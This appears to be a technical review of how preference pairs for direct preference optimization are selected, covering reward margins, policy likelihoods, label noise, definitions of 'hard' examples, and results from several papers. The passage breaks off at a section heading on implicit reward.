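# Selecting preference pairs for DPO by reward score and policy confidence, and whether hard examples help

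## Preference pairs, DPO and the meanings of a hard example

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, by raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a model of human judgments and then uses that model to train the language model. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes DPO as "now a standard objective".

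A language model can write dozens of responses to one prompt, a second model can score them, and any two responses with different scores can form a training example. This easily produces more pairs than one wants to train on. Researchers can choose which to keep using the scores and the probability that the language model itself gives each response, which shows how closely its ranking of the responses already matches the scores. Those who use both signals disagree about whether hard examples are the most useful or the most harmful, and they do not all define "hard" the same way.

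### From a candidate pool to a preference pair

The language model being trained is the *policy*, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). DPO also needs a *reference policy*, π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of DPO training. A *reward model* is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response's quality.

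A *preference pair* is a prompt with a chosen response, written y⁺ here, and a rejected one, y⁻. In the original recipe, the model wrote two responses and a person picked one. Many recent pipelines use a reward model instead of a person and sample more than two responses, which together form the *candidate pool* for that prompt. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sample five responses per prompt, score them all, and take the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the scores were 3.1, 2.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −1.5, the pair would have a *reward margin* (chosen minus rejected) of 4.6, and the other nine possible pairs would go unused.

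A pool of n responses contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the surplus grows quickly. In one experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used all six pairs per opening, a manageable 150,000 in total. In *CRPO*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 translations per source sentence, which gives 2,016 pairs. Their method for machine translation looks for pairs where the model "is uncertain or underperforms".

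Selection also matters for datasets that already exist. UltraFeedback, the one that comes up most often, contains about 61,000 prompts with responses that language models have rated.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects "this response is better" to a numerical score. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is equivalent to the Elo system for rating chess players. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

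P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it, and DPO relies on this.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β times the policy's divergence from the reference policy. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. This problem has a known exact solution:

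π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can afford to compute. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the *implicit reward*. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

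DPO puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and maximizes the probability of the observed labels. For a single pair, define the log-ratio margin

Δ = log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The DPO loss on that pair is −log σ(βΔ), and the loss on a dataset is the average over its pairs. βΔ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. It is one form of what this report calls the *policy margin*, meaning the policy's own signal for the chosen response minus its signal for the rejected one.

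The DPO loss does not include a reward model. If a reward model was used to build the pairs, it only determines which response is labeled chosen and which rejected, and the size of the reward margin is lost. A pair with scores of 9 and 2 enters the loss in the same way as a pair with scores of 6.1 and 6.0. Selecting pairs by their reward margin is one way to use that information.

### How much weight a pair gets

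The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Applying this to the loss, and noting that π_ref is frozen and contributes nothing, gives the gradient for one pair:

∇loss = −β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−βΔ) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pair contributes to the update. (The appendix of the DPO paper prints this weight with the two responses swapped; the main text has the correct version.) At β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, the weight has the following values.

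| Log-ratio margin Δ | Policy margin βΔ | Weight σ(−βΔ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (policy favours the rejected response) | −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 (policy favours neither) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +20 (policy favours the chosen response) | +2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

A margin of 20 can come from small changes per token, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If two responses are each 200 tokens long, a shift of 0.05 per token, up for one response and down for the other, produces a margin of 20.

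The weight rises steadily as the policy gets a pair more wrong, which is the basic argument for training on hard pairs. About four pairs at Δ = +20 have the same total weight as one pair at Δ = 0, so training on a dataset full of pairs the policy already ranks correctly mostly wastes computation. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reason from this formula in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* to choose which pairs to send to a judge for labelling. They pick pairs whose two implicit rewards are far apart, hoping the judge will sometimes disagree with the policy. At β = 0.1 and a gap of 20 in the log-ratios, the pair has a weight of 0.88 if the judge disagrees and 0.12 if it agrees.

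The formula gives a good reason to drop easy pairs, but a much weaker reason to prefer pairs the policy gets badly wrong over pairs on which it is undecided. Going from Δ = +20 to Δ = 0 multiplies the weight by four, but going from 0 to any negative value can at most double it.

The weights also depend on β. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.01, at which the same three margins give nearly equal weights of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. A smaller β also lets the policy drift further from the reference, so the margins tend to grow. The gradient depends on both the weight and the length of the bracketed vector, which differs from pair to pair, so a high weight does not guarantee a large update.

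At the first step of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so Δ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.50. DPO's loss therefore cannot rank pairs before training begins. Ranking them at that point requires either the policy's plain log-likelihoods or implicit rewards from another model that has already been through preference training.

### The same weight on a wrong label

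If the label is wrong, so that y⁺ is really the worse response, and the policy ranks the two correctly, the formula raises the pair's weight as if the policy had made a large mistake. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *ROPO*, and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) identifies the same factor as the one that amplifies mismatched pairs. If the policy separates two responses by a log-ratio margin of 20 in the right direction, a correct label gives the pair a weight of 0.12 and a wrong label gives it 0.88, about seven times as much.

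Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy, whether people or language models supplied them. They also derive how random label flips change the policy that DPO converges to. If the true probability that a judge prefers y₁ is P, and a share η of labels (below one half) is flipped at random, the optimal policy's implied probability becomes P + (1 − 2P)η. With P = 0.9 and η = 0.3, that is 0.66, so the policy still favors y₁, but much less strongly. In experiments on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports that DPO's preference accuracy was 63.6% with the original labels and fell as more labels were flipped.

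Selecting the pairs that the policy gets "wrong", meaning those where it disagrees with the label, can raise the share of mislabelled pairs above the dataset's overall rate. The policy and the label disagree exactly when one is right about which response is better and the other is wrong. Suppose each is wrong on one pair in five. Then half of the pairs on which they disagree are mislabelled, however their errors overlap, compared with a fifth of the whole dataset. If the policy is more accurate than the labels, most of the pairs on which they disagree are mislabelled. Selecting these pairs is therefore a good idea only to the extent that the labels are more reliable than the policy.

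*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt from a widely used dataset on which the reward model scored the incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one. The language model's implicit rewards favoured the correct answer by 5.5. If the pair is labelled by the reward model's scores, the policy margin is −5.5, and DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.996, almost the maximum, while training the model towards the incorrect answer.

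Label noise is probably not the only reason hard pairs hurt training. Gao and colleagues took the 40% of a dataset that their measure ranked as most difficult and flipped all the labels. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that label errors are not the main cause and that the pairs exceed the model's capacity. The test rules out the possibility that most of the difficult labels were backwards, but it is weaker evidence against a sizeable minority of errors, because flipping every label would correct those and make the rest wrong.

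### Four things called hard

Suppose a reward model scores answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" from 0 to 10. The scores and margins in these examples are invented.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close pair | The reward margin is small | "Canberra." scores 8.1 and "It's Canberra." scores 8.0 |
| Undecided pair | The policy margin is near zero | "Canberra." scores 8.1 and "Sydney." scores 1.5, but the policy margin is 0.1 |
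| Contradicted pair | The policy margin is negative | The same two answers, with a policy margin of −2 |
| Hard prompt | All the sampled responses score badly | A request for a difficult proof, where five attempts score between 0.5 and 2.0 |

A pair can be hard in one of these senses but not in another. The Canberra–Sydney pair is not close at all, but it can be undecided, contradicted or easy depending on the policy. For example, it can be contradicted for a small model and easy for a large one.

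Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call a pair "difficult" when its two responses have similar ratings. They use the ratings that come with the dataset, so measuring difficulty needs no extra computation. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than 1.0 apart, and their stricter cut-off of 0.5 leaves 7,387 difficult pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score margin of 0.1 means that a fresh judgment would go the other way 48% of the time. Dataset ratings are not on the Bradley-Terry scale, but one would still expect labels to be least reliable for close pairs. *PLC-DPO* accordingly treats some labels as ties, rather than only as correct or flipped.

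Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, call a pair difficult when the gap between its implicit rewards is small, so they have undecided pairs in mind. They justify selecting such pairs by saying that the gradient weight reaches its maximum of one half at a gap of zero, but that is true only if one ignores negative gaps. Their own next step shows the weight approaching 1 as the gap becomes more negative. They set this case aside on the grounds that well-aligned data should not contain such pairs. But their selection rule sorts pairs by the signed gap, smallest first, so it selects any contradicted pairs in the dataset before the undecided ones that their argument is about.

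Huang et al. and Muldrew et al. instead measure the absolute difference between the two implicit rewards, so a pair whose label the policy strongly contradicts counts as one on which the policy is certain. The mislabelled pair with a policy margin of −5.5 is among the hardest in the dataset when sorted by signed gap, but among the easiest when sorted by absolute gap. Two methods described as favouring pairs with a "small implicit reward margin" can therefore treat the same pair in opposite ways.

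Gao and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss on held-out data. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and compute the loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this three times with new splits and average each pair's three losses. Because the loss is −log σ(βΔ), it rises as Δ falls, and a single loss above 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) means that the model ranked the rejected response higher. The most difficult examples are therefore contradicted pairs, followed by undecided ones. The contradiction is stronger than usual because the models had already trained on thousands of similar pairs. Gao and colleagues argue for leaving out the most difficult examples.

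The difficulty of a hard prompt lies in the prompt itself rather than in the comparison between responses. Xiao and colleagues sample ten responses to each prompt and average their rewards; a low average marks a hard prompt. To check this measure, they had GPT-4o independently rate the difficulty of a sample of prompts. They sorted both sets of ratings into four levels, and the levels matched in more than 85% of cases. Difficulty partly carries over from one model to another. When they ranked the UltraFeedback prompts separately for two models, the rank correlation was about 0.68, and more than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quarter for one model were also in the hardest quarter for the other. A hard prompt can still yield a pair that is neither close nor contradicted. In the proof example, the best and worst attempts are 1.5 points apart and the policy may well rank them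 correctly, but the chosen response is still bad.

Pang and colleagues list several other measures that researchers have tried, including prompt length and the model's perplexity on the responses (how improbable the text is under the model).

### How the experiments keep score

Most of the experiments on chat models report results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard or both. In each benchmark, a strong language model judges the trained model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model.

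AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Its score is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's answer. Such judges favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. The paper corrects for this with a *length-controlled win rate*, which is calculated by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then setting the length term to zero. The correction narrows the range in the same test to 41.9% to 51.6%, and raises the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers,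 from 0.94 to 0.98.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by automatically filtering 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500 demanding ones. A judge compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with a baseline answer from an early GPT-4. It does this twice, once in each order, and rates its preference on a five-point scale. A Bradley-Terry model then converts the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

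If each prompt yielded a simple win or loss, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on the benchmark with 805 prompts and 2.2 on the one with 500. A lead of one or two points for one selection method over another is therefore weak evidence by itself.

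## Choosing pairs by reward score alone

Conventional selection rules use only the reward model's scores and ignore the policy's probabilities. They differ in how many responses they keep and how large a reward margin they require. The five responses from the earlier example, with scores of 3.1, 2.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −1.5, show the differences.

### Keeping only the best response

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. It can be made into a training method by fine-tuning the policy to imitate the top response for each prompt (3.1 in the example). The other responses are discarded rather than used as rejected responses, so this method doesn't involve DPO. Many papers call it "rejection sampling", though statisticians use that term for something more specific.

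*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared imitating the best response with several ways of building pairs. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model and scored them with a separate reward model. On prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, imitating the best response left the model's win rate on 300 AlpacaEval questions unchanged at 60.2%, while DPO with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected raised it to 72.5%. (This is the original AlpacaEval, which has a weaker baseline than AlpacaEval 2, so the numbers are not comparable with later ones.) But on prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, with a weaker reward model, the two methods reached 68.2% and 69.2%, which is no real difference given standard errors of about 2.7 points.

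Cui and colleagues fine-tuned two models for translation on the best of 64 candidates. One model's score on the quality metric COMET-22 barely changed, from 0.8559 to 0.8563, and the other's fell from 0.8362 to 0.8201. The policy can already write the top response, so imitating it may not teach it much. Khaki and colleagues also blame the discarding of the other n − 1 responses.

### Sampling from the policy that DPO aims for

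Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) is a softer version of best-of-n that also produces pairs. DPO tries to estimate π*, the exact solution of the reward-maximization problem. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that the best data for this would be pairs of responses drawn from π* itself. RSO can't sample from π* directly, so it samples from π_ref and discards some of the responses.

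Rejection sampling in the statistical sense does this. To draw from a target distribution p using proposals from another distribution q, find a constant M such that M·q(y) is at least p(y) for every y, then accept each proposal with probability p(y)/(M·q(y)). Here the target is π* and the proposal is π_ref, so their ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, and the smallest M that works is the largest value of that ratio, exp(r_max/β)/Z. Dividing one by the other cancels the incomputable Z:

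probability of accepting y = exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β).

The true r_max is the highest reward of any possible response. RSO substitutes the highest reward in the candidate pool, so the accepted responses follow π* only approximately, and more closely as the pool grows. For the example pool, the acceptance probabilities at the start are:

| Score | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
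| 2.8 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.015 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| −1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |

As β approaches zero, the algorithm accepts only the top response, which is best-of-n. With a very large β, it accepts everything, which amounts to sampling from the reference policy. A smaller β therefore means more trust in the reward model. The algorithm removes accepted responses from the pool, recomputes r_max from what remains, and continues until it has accepted enough. Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates, accepted eight, paired them off, and used a ranking model to choose the better response in each of the four pairs. The procedure doesn't require a large reward margin within a pair. Because most low-scoring responses are rejected before pairing, the pairs usually compare two fairly good responses.

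On summaries of Reddit posts, a large language model judged RSO's output better than the dataset's reference summaries 71.9% of the time. The rate was 69.0% for training on pairs of unfiltered samples, 67.7% for DPO on existing human preference data, and 53.8% for imitating the best response. On HH dialogues, the same four methods scored 41.0%, 39.6%, 24.0% and 25.0%. Most of the gain over existing data in dialogue came from using the policy's own responses with a reward model's labels, and the rejection step added only 1.4 points. Human raters favored RSO by a wider margin. Choosing among the outputs of the three DPO-trained models, they picked RSO's summaries 48% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on existing data and 10% for the one trained on unfiltered samples. For dialogue, they picked RSO 31% of the time, the existing-data model 15%, and the unfiltered-sample model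 22%.

### Best against worst, or every pair above a threshold

Best-versus-worst pairing, which the earlier example used, produces one pair per prompt with the largest reward margin available, however small that happens to be.

RS-DPO, the method that Khaki and colleagues propose, instead considers every pair in the pool and keeps those for which

σ((r_i − r_j)/τ) > η.

With the temperature τ set to 1, the left-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability that response i beats response j. A threshold of η = 0.85 then requires a reward margin above log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. Seven of the ten pairs in the example pool pass. In the actual experiment, each of the 10,300 prompts had 16 responses, which gave 120 pairs per prompt and about 1.24 million in all. This threshold kept 2.6% of them. The number of pairs kept per prompt can range from zero to dozens.

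The table gives the results on HH prompts. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Selection rule | Training examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best response only | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| Best against a random other response | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
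| Margin above 2.20 (η = 0.90) | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| Margin above 1.73 (η = 0.85) | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| Margin above 1.39 (η = 0.80) | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The loosest threshold scored clearly highest on AlpacaEval, but on WebGPT prompts with the same reward model it scored lowest of the three, at 67.6% against 71.9% and 74.9%. Two nearly equivalent settings also provide an unplanned check on the noise. Lowering τ to 0.8 at η = 0.85 sets almost the same margin as η = 0.80 at τ = 1, and the two settings selected nearly the same number of pairs (63,796 and 63,938), but the resulting models scored 77.3% and 79.7%. Differences of two points between rules in this table therefore mean little, and best-versus-worst pairing is not clearly worse than the two stricter thresholds. Khaki and colleagues report that RS-DPO stayed ahead on MT-Bench after they cut its data to match the number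 of prompts, so they don't attribute its advantage to the amount of data alone.

### Ranking translations by agreement

Translation researchers have another way to score candidates, which needs no human reference translation. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) scoring rates a candidate by how much it resembles the rest of the pool. If H is the pool and u is a metric of similarity between translations, the score is

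S(y) = (1/|H|) · Σ u(y, y′), summed over all y′ in H.

MBR gives a high score to a translation that roughly agrees with most of the others, so one with an invented clause scores badly. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 32 candidates need about a thousand. Systems that use MBR to choose their final output make these comparisons for every sentence they translate. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used MBR only during training, to build preference pairs for DPO. Their trained models, generating a single translation without MBR, roughly matched the original models with MBR.

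They also compared rules for picking pairs from the ranked list. On Chinese-to-English translation, the untrained model scored about 60 on the metric BLEURT. Pairing the best candidate with the worst gave 63.3 with eight candidates and 63.9 with 32. Adding the middle candidate, to make a best–middle pair and a middle–worst pair, gave 63.9 with eight and 63.6 with 32. Pairing each candidate with the next one down gave 62.5 with eight but only 60.4 with 32, which is almost no improvement over the untrained model. Neighbours in a longer list are closer together, so this rule fills the dataset with close pairs. Skipping some ranks between the two members of a pair recovered much of the lost improvement, raising the score to 62.9.

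### How extreme the rejected response should be

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the widest reward margin, but the results can get worse as the pool of responses grows. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this rule on UltraFeedback prompts and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 23.8% before training, 45.2% with pools of five, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

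To find out which end of the range was responsible, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for each prompt. They then picked seven responses: the minimum, the maximum, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven positions make 21 possible pairs, and each pair gave one dataset. They trained four models on each dataset, which produced 84 policies.

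Taking the chosen response at μ + 2σ and the rejected one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases and scored 48.2% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pairing the best response with the worst from the same pools scored 43.1%. The close pair at μ + 2σ and μ + σ scored 34.6%, still 11 points above the untrained model. Close pairs were much less useful in this experiment but did no harm, since none of the 84 policies did worse than its starting point.

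A smaller set of runs with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern in more detail:

| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response is the one with the highest reward, it makes little difference whether the rejected response's reward is average or two standard deviations below average. Performance falls much more when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one or scores nearly as high as the chosen one. The results support avoiding both extremes more strongly than they support the paper's emphasis on μ − 2σ.

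Xiao, Ye and colleagues argue that the lowest-scoring response works badly as the rejected one because its large margin below the best response saturates the loss and leaves little to learn. They point out that the expected margin between the best and worst of n normally distributed scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n). But the reward model's scores do not enter the DPO loss, so the argument also needs the assumption that the policy quickly learns to separate these extreme pairs. The training curves support that assumption. Of the six datasets they tracked, the best-versus-worst dataset reached the lowest loss, yet it produced a worse model than several of the others. The lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is also likely to be unusual, such as text that repeats itself or breaks off, so learning to avoid it probably does little to correct the policy's ordinary mistakes.

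In practice, they take the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all n as the chosen response. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normally distributed scores it lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Judging by the table, the difference does not matter much. With this method, performance did improve with larger pools, rising steadily from five samples to 200, apart from a slight drop after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

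The gain from hundreds of samples is modest, though. The 49.1% in the table is about four points above the paper's run with five samples per prompt, but only 0.9 points above the 48.2% that an earlier paper reported for DPO with five samples on the same model.

### The argument for large and consistent margins

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a theoretical reason to drop close pairs. Most datasets contain one judgment per pair, even though different judges might disagree. Let z be the reward margin and p the probability that a judge prefers y⁺. With many judgments per pair, the expected loss would be −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z). With a single label, training uses −log σ(z). The difference between the two losses is (1 − p)z, and the paper writes its mean square as

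[Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] · E(z²).

The first factor is small when p is high on average and varies little from pair to pair. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing pairs with large and similar reward margins.

The derivation splits the average into two factors, which requires p and z to vary independently, but in the paper's setup p is σ(z). For a single pair, the error is then z·σ(−z). This error is zero when z is zero, peaks at about 0.28 when z is near 1.3, and falls again for larger margins. Moderately close pairs therefore cause more error than the closest ones, so the analysis does not really justify the filter.

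The experiments are more convincing. Lin and colleagues took 512 pairs from the HH dataset, had GPT-4 judge each one 12 times, and sorted them by the absolute difference between a reward model's scores. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. The labels of close pairs in this dataset are therefore little better than coin flips, which is a simpler reason to remove them.

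For reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on all the data, kept the pairs with the largest reward differences, and trained a second reward model on those. Using the second model raised Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, with GPT-4 as judge, from 80.1% to 89.8%. Mistral-7B's rose from 64.3% to 75.0%. For DPO, they calculated the differences from the implicit rewards of a model already trained with DPO, so this version relies on the absolute policy margin rather than a separate reward model. Training on the top 60% of pairs gave a win rate of 73.6%, against 66.8% for the full dataset and 62.2% for the best random subset. These figures are the best of several proportions tried, which inflates them a little, but not enough to explain gains of seven to eleven points. The reinforcement learning results got worse again when less than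 about half the data was kept, and they suspect this was because the remaining preferences were too simple.

Once a minimum margin is in place, raising it seems to matter much less. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested five margins in Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeatedly samples new responses and trains on pairs of them. Raising the required difference in ratings from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a margin of three. The sweep had no run without a filter, so it can't show whether filtering helps.

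### The thresholds in LLM-jp-4

Current systems combine several of these rules. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Japanese open-model project LLM-jp built the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models it released in 2026. The team sampled four responses per prompt from each model after supervised fine-tuning. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, for safety prompts, from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. If several tied for the lowest score, up to two could serve as rejected responses in separate pairs.

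A pair then had to pass three tests:

- The chosen response had to score above 6 for helpfulness, or above 3 for safety.
- The margin had to be at least 2 points for helpfulness, or 1 for safety.
- The longer final answer could be at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one, in tokens.

This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The first test removes hard prompts, which a rule based only on the margin would not do. The third test guards against a judge's bias toward long answers. The small pool also avoids the problem with extreme minimums, since the worst of four responses is rarely an outlier.

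*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a similar rule to train a model to put another model's internal activations into words. It pairs the best and worst of eight candidates and requires a margin above 0.2. A candidate that has collapsed into repetition can be the rejected response but not the chosen one. Given the results for the minimum in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, excluding such candidates entirely might be worth testing.

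### Where reward scores mislead

Choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses that the reward model overrates. If half of the variance in scores within a pool comes from real quality and half from random error, both normally distributed, then on average half of the top response's lead over the mean is error. The top scorer of five leads by about 1.2 standard deviations, of which 0.6 is error. With 200 responses, the lead is about 2.7, of which 1.4 is error. Real reward models can do worse, because their errors are not random and a policy can learn to exploit them.

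Yang and colleagues saw this problem with BLEURT, the metric that supplied their MBR scores. With a weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy (β = 0.1), training raised BLEURT from 60.3 to 64.5, but two other translation metrics fell sharply, BLEU from 16.4 to 9.9 and COMET from 77.0 to 71.3, and the model began to repeat itself. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.7), BLEURT still rose to 63.3, and the other metrics did not fall sharply. In the RSO experiments, replacing the four pairs with a knockout tournament, which favours high-reward responses, raised the win rate according to the reward model from 92.4% to 93.4%, but the win rate according to the independent judge fell slightly, from 71.9% to 71.7%.

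A minimum margin does not guard against confident mistakes. The mislabelled pair from Huang and colleagues has a reward margin of 6.2, so it would pass almost any margin filter. The filter of Lin and colleagues uses the absolute difference in reward, so it also keeps pairs in which the rejected response scores much higher than the chosen one.

A single threshold is also stricter for some prompts than for others. When Cui and colleagues applied RS-DPO to translation with a margin of 0.6, it kept about three pairs per sentence from English to Chinese, but from English to German it kept pairs for only 20% of sentences. The number of pairs kept also depends on the reward model. On WebGPT prompts, Khaki and colleagues' strictest threshold kept 12,611 pairs with their better reward model but 3,449 with the weaker one, whose scores were bunched more tightly around the mean. *Finding the Sweet Spot*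 instead measures margins in standard deviations for each prompt. But if all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, two of them can still lie four standard deviations apart, and the label on that pair will be mostly noise.

Even with a perfect reward model and a separate threshold for every prompt, the policy would learn little from many of the selected pairs, because the reward margin doesn't show whether the policy already ranks the two responses correctly. Cui and colleagues plotted the policy's log-likelihoods for the pairs that RS-DPO, RSO and best-versus-worst MBR selected, and found that the policy already tended to give the chosen translation the higher likelihood. This is almost built into MBR, since a candidate that resembles many other samples probably comes from a region where the policy puts much of its probability. All three rules scored below CRPO, which adds the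 policy's likelihoods to the reward margin.

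## Measuring how confident the policy is

Cui and colleagues plotted log-likelihoods, which are one of several measures of how strongly a policy favours a response. Five of these measures recur in work on selecting preference pairs.

| Signal | What one computes | What it describes | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | The sum of the log-probabilities of a response's tokens | One response | The policy |
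| Average log-likelihood | That sum divided by the number of tokens | One response | The policy |
| Implicit reward | β times the total log-likelihood under the policy minus the total under the reference policy | One response | The policy and the reference policy |
| Held-out DPO loss | The DPO loss on a pair that the model has not trained on | A labelled pair | Separately trained models and the reference policy |
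| Entropy estimate | The average negative log-likelihood of several sampled responses | A prompt | The policy |

The policy's confidence in a pair can be measured by the margin between its log-likelihoods for the two responses or by the margin between their implicit rewards. These margins can have opposite signs, so the same pair may be hard by one measure and easy by the other.

### Total and average log-likelihood

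A token's log-probability is never above zero, so adding tokens to a reply can't raise its total log-probability. Suppose a policy gives every token of a 20-token reply a probability of 0.5, and every token of a 200-token reply a probability of 0.8. The total log-probabilities are −13.9 and −44.6, so the short reply is more than 20 trillion times as probable, even though the policy gave each of its tokens a lower probability.

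If the long reply is the chosen one, the policy margin is −30.8 and the pair looks badly contradicted. Selecting contradicted pairs by this margin will therefore favor pairs whose chosen response is longer. The problem should be smaller in translation, where candidates for the same sentence have similar lengths.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) proposed a variant of DPO whose reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by a constant. In the example, the short reply averages −0.69 and the long one −0.22, so the long reply now scores higher. Removing the division by length cut the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral-7B model from 21.5% to 11.9% and made its output long and repetitive. Measuring confidence by total log-likelihood favours short responses, but training on it can have the opposite effect, because the policy has to inflate the probability of long chosen responses to raise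 their totals above those of short rejected ones.

Average log-likelihood also correlates with length. On held-out responses, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of 0.34 for a model trained with SimPO and 0.59 for one trained with DPO. Longer responses tended to have higher averages, perhaps because the model has more context when predicting later tokens. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single error. If one wrong name in a 200-token answer has a log-probability 5 lower than the right name would have, the total falls by 5 but the average by only 0.025.

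Both signals also combine the effects of wording and content. A policy may give "Canberra." a much higher likelihood than an equally correct full sentence because it usually answers in one word.

### Implicit reward, and why it starts at zero

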